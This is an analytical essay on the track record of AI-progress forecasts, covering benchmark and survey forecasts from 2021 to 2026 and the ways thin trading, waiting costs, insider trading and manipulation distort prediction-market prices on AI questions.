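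Hypermind's software limited how much forecasters could spread out their probabilities, which might explain some of the error. Eli Lifland, who published forecasts on the same questions, thought there was a 40% chance that the limit explained his miss on MMLU. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above the 95th percentile of his forecast even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026 using software without this limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

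The size of the MATH miss also depended on a single publication. Results for a new model, Minerva, raised the record from 7% to 50% on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

A year later the record on MATH was 69.6%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that this result was at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt registered in July 2022, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus made similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but again predicted far too low a score on MMLU, although they had one more month of information than Steinhardt.

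Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, the tournament's AI experts next, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because they had missed the news about Minerva. The ranking is rough because it covers only two benchmarks and because the tournament had not asked about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its participants against Metaculus's newer forecast for 2024 instead of an actual result. Still, it suggests that one crowd can underestimate progress when another does not.

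### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

The tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus had 111 questions, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* tests the forecasts on these questions for bias by checking where each result fell in the forecast distribution when the question closed. If forecasts are unbiased, about a tenth of the results should fall below the 10th percentile and half below the median. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so a high percentile always means that forecasters expected too little progress.

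The 69 questions show no bias as a whole, but the opposite errors appear when Prieto splits them by subject.

| Subject | Resolved questions | Progress faster than the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 21 |
| Numbers of research papers | 17 | 2 |
| Computing power | 10 | 2 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 |

The bias in forecasts of economic indicators could easily be due to chance, and many of the benchmark misses were small in absolute terms. On one test of finding objects in images, the median forecast for June 2021 was 57.4 and the result was 58.7, above 97% of the forecast distribution. Forecasters were nearly certain that the record would barely change. Since a record can only stay the same or improve, this kind of overconfidence leads them to underestimate progress.

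The other subjects are harder to read as overestimates of AI progress. Prieto notes that the supercomputers in the compute questions mostly run numerical simulations, and that paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The biggest misses on computing power were for graphics cards, whose prices rose because of supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. In January 2022 the best card gave about a third as much performance per dollar as forecasters had expected, but this is weak evidence about how fast researchers were improving AI.

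The forecasts' average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. These scores use base-2 logarithms, and a forecast spread evenly over the permitted range scores 0. Forecasters therefore typically gave the true value 1.6 times the probability density that an even spread would, compared with 4.5 times for all resolved numeric questions.

An earlier series of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020 scored 1.766 on the 11 numeric questions that had resolved, and Prieto found no bias in the series. On its 23 Yes/No questions, the recalibration slope is about 2.1, which would mean the forecasts were too close to 50%. But the interval runs from about 1 to 7, so the forecasts may have needed no correction.

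Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected to comparing 0.701 with 2.17. Prieto had used forecasts from the moment each question closed, and many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Mühlbacher thought a score averaged over each question's life would be fairer, although he expected it to give a similar picture. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat. He responded to Mühlbacher's example of the two dice by saying that forecasters should be compared with a better baseline when one exists, but that an even spread had seemed the best available for these questions.

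Prieto was about 80% confident that the underestimate of benchmark progress was real so far, but thought forecasters had probably begun to learn from it. Metaculus then opened a question on how much its Community Prediction would continue to underestimate benchmark progress. The answer would directly test whether the bias persisted, but later reviews of AI forecasts don't report one. The next large set of benchmark forecasts came from a survey.

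### The 2025 survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents did not trade, so the results are medians of stated forecasts, not market prices. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, later compared the survey results with what had happened by the end of 2025.

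| Measure | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
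| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their combined median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was accurate partly because the errors of earlier and later respondents canceled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of 24%, which already exceeded the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave higher forecasts, which turned out to be somewhat too high.

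Respondents underestimated the top score on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points, and about half of that error may come from the survey materials. The organizers listed the record as 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. Some respondents also thought that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores because they might attract scrutiny.

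A similar problem explains only part of the revenue miss. The $4.7 billion starting figure for OpenAI's revenue dated from August 2024, and the rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year.

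The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three resolved Yes in Epoch AI's review. (OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer.)

The respondents were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A more skeptical group might have underestimated benchmark progress by more. But within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

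AI 2027, a more aggressive forecast from the same period, did overshoot. Published in April 2025, the scenario described month by month how AI might overtake human researchers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by the scenario's creators, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the actual record then was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, was slightly higher than the scenario predicted.

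### What forecasters expected of 2026

AI Digest repeated the survey in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, how much AI speeds up research, and public opinion. One concerned the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copied that question, and in March its traders gave these probabilities:

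| Highest score in 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 165 | 17% |
| 165–170 | 21% |
| 170–175 | 29% |
| 175–180 | 19% |
| 180 or more | 14% |

The median of this distribution is about 172. The record reached 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That was above the earlier trend but within the range the traders thought most likely. Only 24 people had traded, and the record could still rise before the end of December.

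Forecasts of AI's "time horizon" have been less stable. The evaluation organization METR defines this as the time a skilled human would need to complete software tasks that a model completes half the time. In January Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, up from about five. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecast already looked much too conservative, although the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

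In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours. This is close to Cotra's original median and well below 40 hours. METR had since introduced new, harder tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to call the January forecast a serious underestimate.

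An expert panel may prove to have been further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

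Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in that time means doubling about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues found that the ordinary time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If the stricter measure grew that fast, it would reach about 7.6 hours by the end of December and 8 hours early in January. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The two measures may grow at different rates, so this comparison does not settle whether the forecasters expected too little progress.

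Cotra had also listed ten tasks in January, five that AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that it probably would not. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. Progress was well ahead of expectations in mathematics and roughly on schedule in video, but AI was still far from being able to plan a 100-guest wedding. Cotra notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

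Benchmark scores and practical usefulness may again be improving at different rates. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A forecaster could therefore predict the index correctly and still overestimate how well the models would do office work.

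### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. For years, forecasters had been estimating when an AI would score high enough for a gold medal.

By early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers known for disagreeing about the speed of progress, had publicly stated their odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at no more than 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later that year, superforecasters gave it a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. Their median dates for a first gold were 2035 and 2030, respectively.

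Metaculus also had a standing question on when an AI would win an Olympiad gold. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 post was surprised that the forecast had hardly moved after Minerva's result on MATH, and wondered whether too few people were forecasting on the question. MATH consists of high school competition problems, so a jump in accuracy from 7% to 50% should probably have brought the expected date closer.

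AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which met the gold-medal standard. The company's systems had scored 28 a year earlier, one point short of gold. A question asking whether AI would reach gold by the end of 2024 would therefore have resolved No by a single point, while the same question with a deadline a year later would have resolved Yes.

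The outcome also depended on how the question was defined. Christiano had first considered forecasting whether an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, which is usually the sixth. No AI solved the sixth problem in 2025, so that version would have resolved No the same week the gold version resolved Yes. In January 2026 Cotra gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in that year's contest, and in July several systems got perfect scores.

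The 2025 result is stronger evidence against the superforecasters' 2.3% than against the other forecasts. An event with a true probability of 8% happens about one time in twelve, and the outcome favors Yudkowsky's 16% over Christiano's 8% by only two to one. Together with the MATH and MMLU results, it makes a stronger case that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress, though all three measure closely related abilities.

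### Why both errors can occur together

Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) found that forecasters leaned toward Yes on binary questions but showed no lean on numeric ones. It uses the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. On 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a deadline, the forecasts implied about 17.5 Yes outcomes, and there were 11. On 16 numeric questions, results were faster or less safe than expected in eight cases and slower or safer in the other eight.

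Binary questions often require more than technical ability to resolve Yes, and each extra condition is another way to resolve No. Dillon gives examples where performance did not improve, apparently because nobody had tried, and where a system met the technical requirements but its creators had not submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required. Many AI contracts are about product releases, company decisions or laws, where faster technical progress may not make Yes more likely. Manifold's early overpricing of about 8 points, part of which comes from its default opening price, is therefore weak evidence of whether traders expect too much AI progress.

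Even on benchmarks, forecasters can underestimate the typical gain while overestimating the chance of a large one. For example, the best model might score 50% on each of ten benchmarks, and forecasters might expect 60% on each in a year, with a 30% chance of at least 70%. They would have made both errors if eight of the scores turned out to be 65% and two 75%.

1. All ten results beat the median forecast of 60%, so forecasters underestimated progress every time.
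2. Only two of the ten reached 70%, so Yes contracts at that threshold were worth 20 cents on average.
3. Anyone who had bought them at the forecasters' probability of 30% would have paid 10 cents too much.

Both errors occur here because forecasters set the middle of their distribution too low but gave large jumps too much probability. In the 2021 MATH forecasts, by contrast, nearly the whole distribution was too low, and a Yes contract on a score of 50% by June 2022 would have been far too cheap. If question writers mostly choose thresholds that require dramatic improvements, forecasters can underestimate ordinary progress and still overprice most of the contracts.

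Forecasters can correctly predict an event but expect it too early. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 report marked this wrong, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. The 2023 report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which was also too early. When traders make this mistake on binary contracts with short deadlines, they overprice Yes.

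**Unresolved questions.** Date questions can make forecasters seem to expect too little progress, because late events are missing from the record. Seven of Dillon's 41 date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast, but this apparent underestimate disappeared when Dillon included the open questions. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of Dillon's analysis. Their forecasts implied that at least about six of those 11 should have happened, but only four had.

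Forecasters do not always lean toward Yes. In the 2025 survey, they gave the three resolved danger-rating questions an average probability of 52%, and all three resolved Yes. Forecasters who expect too little of the technology can give a binary question too low a probability when technical ability is the main obstacle.

### A lasting bias or a few shared surprises

Dillon calculated that there was a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer Yes outcomes if the forecasts were right and the 41 questions were independent. But AI questions are not independent, because a single new model can settle several at once. Dillon called the evidence weak for this reason. An average correlation of just 0.05 between outcomes would raise the standard deviation of the number of Yes outcomes from about 2.9 to 5.0, and the chance of 11 or fewer to about 12%.

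The Metaculus tournament has the same problem. Its 32 resolved benchmark questions cover only 13 benchmarks or indexes, nearly all of them at two or three dates, so forecasters who misjudged how fast one record would rise could miss up to three questions. The 17 questions on research papers concern six fields over overlapping periods, so a single slowdown in publishing could account for many of the misses. Prieto tested for significance as if the questions were independent, which makes the difference between subjects look more certain than it is.

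A lasting bias should produce errors in the same direction even when the surprises differ, but so far the record is mixed. Forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH in 2022, then Metaculus forecasters predicted it about right in 2023. In 2025, survey respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench, although both tests involve programming. Forecasters were slightly too optimistic about economic indicators in the tournament, then underestimated AI revenue by almost half.

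The verdict on a forecast can change within a year, as it did for AI 2027. At the start of 2026, its creators found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. By November, METR had estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Anyone who had slowed the scenario down by a third in January would have made it less accurate on this measure.

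Most of the largest misses on benchmarks have nevertheless been underestimates. That is a reason to take large upward surprises seriously, but it does not justify adding a fixed number of points to every forecast. Some survey respondents seem to have made that kind of adjustment after o3, and they overshot on FrontierMath.

There is some evidence that forecasters have become better at judging their own uncertainty. Half of all results should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles of a forecast. Only 2 of Dillon's 16 numeric results did, compared with 31 of 69 in the Metaculus tournament. In the 2025 survey, respondents could give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. An average of 81% of these ranges contained it across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for AI revenue. The improvement is uncertain because the groups and questions differ, and because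 all the ranges for a benchmark depend on the same result.

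## Thin trading, distant dates and inside information

A market price can be misleading even when the traders judge AI progress well. The price may reflect only a few hundred dollars in bets, traders may have little reason to correct it when the question won't resolve for years, and some of them may already know the answer.

### How much money stands behind AI contracts

Polymarket's monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model are among the better-funded questions about AI, but their volume varies more than tenfold. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists $36.3 million for December 2025 and $4.2 million for October 2026. Kalshi's version asks which individual model will lead, and its October volume was about $97,000. Even that figure overstates the money at stake, because it counts every contract at its face value of one dollar. Someone who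 buys 1,000 contracts at 3 cents each pays $30 but adds $1,000 to the volume.

Narrower questions attract much less trading. The table draws on Accrue, Struct's *Best AI model on June 20?* and Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public).

| Polymarket question | Total volume | How it was spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best company, February 2026 | $22.5 million | $4.1 million on Google, $3.8 million on the winner, Anthropic | Accrue |
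| Third-best company, February 2026 | $233,000 | At most $36,000 on any company | Accrue |
| Best model on 17 April 2026 | $67,000 | $40,000 on the favorite | Accrue |
| Best model on 20 June | $8,000 | 493 transactions by 105 traders | Struct |
| Anthropic's IPO valuation | $319,000 | $127,000 on a range priced at 18% | Polymarket |

In the largest of these events, 14 of the 25 contracts had no trades. Most were placeholders with names such as "Company M". Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* shows five similar placeholders at 50 cents each in July 2026, all with zero volume. Automatically collected price data should exclude these placeholders, because their 50-cent prices don't reflect anyone's forecast. Losing companies can also account for much of the volume. Of the $7.5 million that Accrue records for November 2025, $2.7 million was on Mistral.

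Volume measures past trades, but someone who wants to trade now depends on the market's depth, which is the quantity on offer at each price. Li, Chaliasos and Xu (2026), in *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets*, examined Polymarket's order books on 24 September 2026. They selected the 673 markets, on all subjects, that had at least two weeks to run and one side priced between 0.5 and 5 cents. In the 514 with thin order books, buying 10,000 shares of the unlikely side typically cost 6.6 times the midpoint between the best bid and ask. For a contract displayed at 3%, that means paying about $1,980 instead of $300. In the 159 deepest markets, the same purchase cost 1.12 times the midpoint.

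Li and colleagues want to replace these order books with a shared pool of capital, so they have an interest in showing that the order books work badly. But their explanation is simple: someone who sells an unlikely outcome at 5 cents has to lock up the other 95 cents until the question resolves, and few people want to do that on a large scale.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) found a similar pattern in 600 Polymarket markets. The typical gap between the best bid and the best ask was about 4% of the price for contracts near 50 cents and 18% for those below 10 cents. The typical market had the equivalent of 32 equally active wallets posting offers, but a tenth of the markets had eight or fewer. The sample excludes markets with fewer than about 100 trades, so many small AI contracts would probably have wider gaps and fewer active wallets. Some of the depth exists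 because Polymarket pays traders daily to keep offers open near the midpoint (Polymarket, *Liquidity Rewards*).

In a thin market, a displayed probability may mean little. On the Anthropic question in early November 2026, the site showed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. A Yes share cost 11.1 cents and a No share 96.8 cents, so the 7% was the midpoint between 11.1 cents and 3.2 cents (100 minus the No price).

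### How a modest order moves a price

A contract on whether "any other model" would be the best AI model on 1 May 2026 was priced at 2 cents the day before it expired. Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1* shows $957 of visible offers and no trades in the previous 24 hours. Suppose a similar contract has a best bid of 1 cent, and sellers offer 1,000 shares at each of 3, 5, 8 and 15 cents.

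1. The midpoint between 1 and 3 cents is 2 cents, so Polymarket displays 2%.
2. A buyer spends $30, $50 and $80 on the three cheapest offers and receives 3,000 shares for $160.
3. The best ask is now 15 cents and the best bid is still 1 cent. Because the gap is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket displays the price of the last trade, which was 8 cents.

The $160 purchase has quadrupled the displayed probability to 8%. Traders who still believe in 2% can't profit directly from the mistake, because the buyer has finished and the best bid is 1 cent. One of them has to post a new offer at 3 cents, lock up 97 cents per share and hope that someone else buys. Several market makers would compete to do this in a busy market, but if nobody has traded all day, the 8% could stay on display until the question resolves.

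Traders have much more reason to correct a price if the buyer still wants more shares. Say the buyer leaves a bid for another 1,000 shares at 8 cents. A trader who sells them puts up $920, gains $80 if the event does not happen and loses the $920 otherwise. If the true chance is 2%, the expected profit is $60, or 6.5% of the money put up, and the contract settles the next day. If the contract had a year to run, the same 6.5% would be only slightly better than a savings account that pays 4%. Over five years, the savings account would earn 21.7%, so a sensible trader would not correct the price.

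The wait for a payout does not explain every gap between prices and informed opinion. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a Kalshi question on which company will lead the LiveBench coding ranking at the end of 2026. In late August, traders were bidding almost 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight experts gave a median chance of 35%. If the panel was right, someone could have sold Yes at 60 cents, putting up 40 cents, and received an average of 65 cents four months later. That gain of more than 60% is far too large to be compensation for waiting. Either the traders disagreed with the panel, or they were bidding for so few contracts that the total profit was too small to justify the effort. Nobody was bidding for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu, so the market gave little indication of their chances.

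Dubach finds that order books tend to be deeper in markets that have been open longer, and finds no sign that they become shallower near resolution after controlling for age, price and volume. Dubach also cites Tsang and Yang's study of Polymarket's contract on the 2024 US presidential election, which found that a trade's effect on the price fell roughly tenfold as the market matured. A contract on which model is best on a single day in April is not open long enough to gain depth in this way.

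### What it costs to wait

Take a contract on an event that everyone knows is impossible, such as a company that has closed releasing a model within five years. Yes should cost nothing. To bet against it, a trader buys No at 1 minus the price of Yes and receives a dollar after five years. In a savings account at 4%, a dollar grows to 1.04⁵, or $1.217, over the same period. The bet therefore beats the account only if

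(1 − price) × 1.217 < 1

which requires a price above 17.8 cents. Below that, even someone with perfect knowledge earns more by leaving the money in the bank.

Waiting for a market to resolve affects buyers of both Yes and No. Suppose the event has a true probability q, and a dollar in the bank would grow to R dollars by the time the market resolves. Buying Yes has a higher expected return than the bank only if the price of Yes is below q/R, and buying No does only if that price is above 1 − (1 − q)/R. Between these two prices, neither purchase is worthwhile. The gap between them is 1 − 1/R, whatever the value of q.

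| Time to resolution | Range of prices that nobody has reason to correct | Highest such price for a 10% event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 cents | 10.3 cents |
| 1 year | 3.8 cents | 13.5 cents |
| 5 years | 17.8 cents | 26.0 cents |
| 10 years | 32.4 cents | 39.2 cents |
| 20 years | 54.4 cents | 58.9 cents |

The calculation assumes that traders hold their contracts until the market resolves. Someone who expects other people to notice the error next month can buy No now and sell it then, so a price near the edge of the range may not last. But selling early means paying the gap between bid and ask, which is often wide in mispriced markets. Traders who dislike risk will also want more than the bank's return, which widens the range.

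Li and colleagues cite a study by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 transactions, in which the prices of unlikely outcomes were too high when resolution was far away. Page and Clemen use a model that explains this by the cost of committing money. Li and colleagues also collected 907 resolved Polymarket questions with an outcome priced between 0.5 and 5 cents a month before resolution. The prices implied that about 21 of these outcomes would happen, and 14 did. A month's interest at 4% explains only about 0.3 cents of the average overpricing of about 0.8 cents, and chance could account for the rest.

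The Anthropic question is listed to end on 31 December 2027. A trader who was certain in early November 2026 that the valuation would not be between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion could have bought No at 96.8 cents and made 3.3%. A savings account paying 4% a year would have earned 4.6% by the end date. The trade would have been worthwhile only if the company sold its shares early enough for the question to resolve well before then, or if the price of No rose in the meantime.

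An exchange can remove most of this cost by paying interest on the money in open positions. Kalshi paid 4.05% when it introduced this interest, reasoning that traders should not have to choose between a trade and a savings account. By March 2026, it listed a variable rate of 3.5%, which also applies to the collateral behind a position. At that rate, a trader who could get 4% elsewhere would give up only half a percentage point a year, and the highest stable price for the impossible five-year event would fall from 18 cents to about 3.

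Polymarket listed a 4% yearly reward in the same month, but only for certain markets. The rate is variable, and the company pays the reward from its own funds. blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* lists elections and changes of national leadership among the eligible subjects but mentions no AI questions. Traders who hold an AI contract without the reward still forgo the full return they could earn elsewhere. The price of a contract that resolves far in the future may therefore need less correction on Kalshi than the same price on Polymarket.

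Traders on Manifold lose no bank interest by betting mana, but they give up the chance to bet the same mana elsewhere. Manifold used to reduce this drawback by lending traders back part of the mana in their open bets, without interest. If a site lends back 2% of the remaining stake each day, for example, half of the original stake is free for other bets after about five weeks. Such loans make distant questions more attractive, but they also let people bet more than they could otherwise afford to lose.

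### Testing a forecast before the question resolves

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2045, but its changes can reveal some errors. If forecasters give an event 30% today and expect to give it 40% next month, they should already be at 40%. A sound forecast can rise or fall by any amount, but its changes should average zero:

Average later forecast = forecast now

Statisticians call a series with this property a martingale. The property also limits how much a forecast should move in total. From a starting probability p until resolution, the squares of its changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a 20% forecast, this is 0.16. If a forecast goes from 20% to 40% and back twice, its squared changes already total 0.16, although it is back at 20% and the question is still open. One forecast may do this by chance, but if hundreds do, much of their movement is noise.

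The price swing from the $160 order fails the same test. Going from 2% to 8% and back adds 0.0072 in squared price changes, more than a third of the 0.0196 expected over the whole life of a 2% forecast. Manifold's opening prices fail a simpler version of the test, because traders tend to lower them on the first day. That error can be detected before any question resolves.

Prices on an exchange need adjusting before they are read as probabilities. If the price of the impossible event starts at its highest stable level, it will fall predictably from about 18 cents five years ahead to 11 cents three years ahead and 4 cents one year ahead, even though every trader knows the event won't happen. Likewise, a contract on general AI within five years could cost 26 cents when the traders all put the probability at 10%. An expected date calculated directly from a series of such prices would be earlier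 than the traders expect.

Metaculus forecasters tie up no money, so their dates are easier to test. The rule applies to the probability that general AI will arrive by a fixed year, but not exactly to the median date, which should tend to move later as long as general AI has not arrived. For example, if the chance of arrival is 5% in every year, the median wait is always about 13.5 years, so each year without general AI makes the median date a year later.

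The actual forecast moved the other way, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. The title of Leong's 2023 post already put general AI ten years away, which is also about 2033. On these three readings, nearly all of the change came in the first three years rather than gradually over the whole period, and someone who expected the trend to continue after 2023 would have been wrong. The forecast may have moved and returned between readings.

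A single large shift is weak evidence of bias because sound forecasts can also change a lot. Suppose that in 2020 forecasters gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2033, and that they now give it 50%. If their forecasts are sound, 10% of the events that start at 10% will happen, and so will half of those that later reach 50%. This means that at most 20% of the events that start at 10% can ever reach 50%. For events that start at 5%, the limit is 10%.

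The Metaculus forecast has thousands of daily values, but they are not independent observations because they all track one question through the same events. Language models improved unexpectedly fast in those years, and other forecasts of general AI that moved at the same time did so for the same reason. People also discuss this question partly because its forecast changed so much, and few write about forecasts that stayed the same.

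Many AI questions with separate causes would provide better evidence. If a rise in forecasts one month regularly predicts another rise the next, forecasters are reacting too slowly. Metaculus's question on an Olympiad gold medal may be an example, since its forecast date hardly moved after the jump on the MATH benchmark. A median forecast could easily react too slowly because it still includes people who forecast once and never return, though their weight declines over time.

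### Trading on confidential information

An employee of an AI company may know that a release has slipped or that a new model has beaten a record. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that in May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google employee with fraudulently making more than $1 million on Polymarket. The employee did not enter a plea at a first court appearance. The charges concern bets on what people were searching for on Google, but a confidential AI release date would be as easy to trade on as confidential search data.

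Kalshi bans insider trading and market manipulation and requires users to prove their identity. *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Joshua Hong, 2026) reports that the company sends a daily record of all trades to its federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and refers suspected misconduct to the authorities. Kalshi told ABC News that it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first three months of 2026. It checks suspicious traders against social media and employment records. These counts come from a company that wants to show it can police itself, and they do not show how many cases involved AI or ended in a finding of guilt.

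Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, says that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Some employers try to prevent insider trading instead. Apple restricted its employees' and contractors' use of prediction markets in November 2026 (AppleInsider, 2026, *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets*).

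The economist Robin Hanson, who helped to develop prediction markets, takes the opposite view of insiders. He told Fortune that "you want them trading", because the purpose of a market is to inform decisions. Suppose a contract on a model's release by 31 October costs 60 cents, and on 20 October an employee learns of a delay. If the employee buys No until the Yes price falls to 10 cents, everyone who reads the price gets a better forecast. The benefit is smaller if the employee waits until 30 October, because hardly anyone will have time to use the final price, even though it will look very accurate in a calibration study.

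Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. For example, a contract might be equally likely to resolve Yes or No, with 10 of every 100 orders coming from insiders who know the answer and 90 from people who buy or sell Yes at random.

1. If the answer is Yes, a maker receives 55 orders to buy Yes (10 from insiders and 45 from others) and 45 orders to sell it. If the answer is No, the numbers are reversed.
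2. So 55% of the Yes shares that the maker sells will pay out, and the maker has to charge at least 55 cents to break even.
3. By the same reasoning, the maker can't pay more than 45 cents for a Yes share.

The insiders have created a gap of 10 cents between bid and ask. Someone who thinks the chance is 54% now has no reason to trade, so the price doesn't reflect their opinion. If enough outsiders leave, insiders will make up a larger share of the orders and the gap will widen further. The market may then be uninformative for months and very accurate for a few days.

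The evidence for the first effect, that well-informed people profit and move prices, is stronger than the evidence for the second. Hong cites a study in which law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir examined bets that won nearly 70% of the time and estimated the traders' profits at $143 million. The win rate alone is weak evidence, since anyone who buys fairly priced contracts at 70 cents will win 70% of the time. The profits are stronger evidence, although skill or a quick reaction to public news can also produce them.

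So far, the idea that outsiders withdraw is mostly a prediction. Dubach finds a typical gap of 2 cents for contracts priced near 50 cents, which in the example above would correspond to insiders placing only about 2% of orders. Polymarket's rewards complicate the comparison, because they allow makers to accept some losses to insiders. Dubach also estimated that better-informed traders typically account for about zero of the cost of trading in the 100 most active markets. But that estimate uses prices from only the first minute after each trade, and news of a delayed release might take weeks to become public. Insiders also probably prefer contracts on a single company's plans, and those contracts are rarely among the 100 most active.

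### Manipulation

In a thin market, someone who wants an AI company to appear to be ahead can cheaply push up the price of its contract, as the $160 order shows. But if others are watching, the manipulator can hold the price up only by continuing to buy from everyone who thinks it is too high. Those sellers can expect to profit, so a persistent manipulator can attract better-informed traders and leave the market deeper than before.

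Sellers respond this way only if the market resolves soon enough. For an event with a 2% chance of happening five years from now, selling Yes at 19 cents still earns less on average than a bank account at 4%. A manipulator could hold the price there without attracting new sellers, though people who already own Yes shares would gladly sell. Paying interest on positions therefore also protects against manipulation.

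For AI contracts, this establishes only a motive and an opportunity. Dubach did measure one kind of deceptive trading on Polymarket, in which people trade with themselves and make a market look busier than it is. It accounted for about 1% of trades in the typical market and 22% in the worst. These are minimum figures, because the method finds only direct trades and quick reversals between two wallets. Such trades need not change the price, but they inflate volume, which is another reason not to treat volume as a measure of how much people know.

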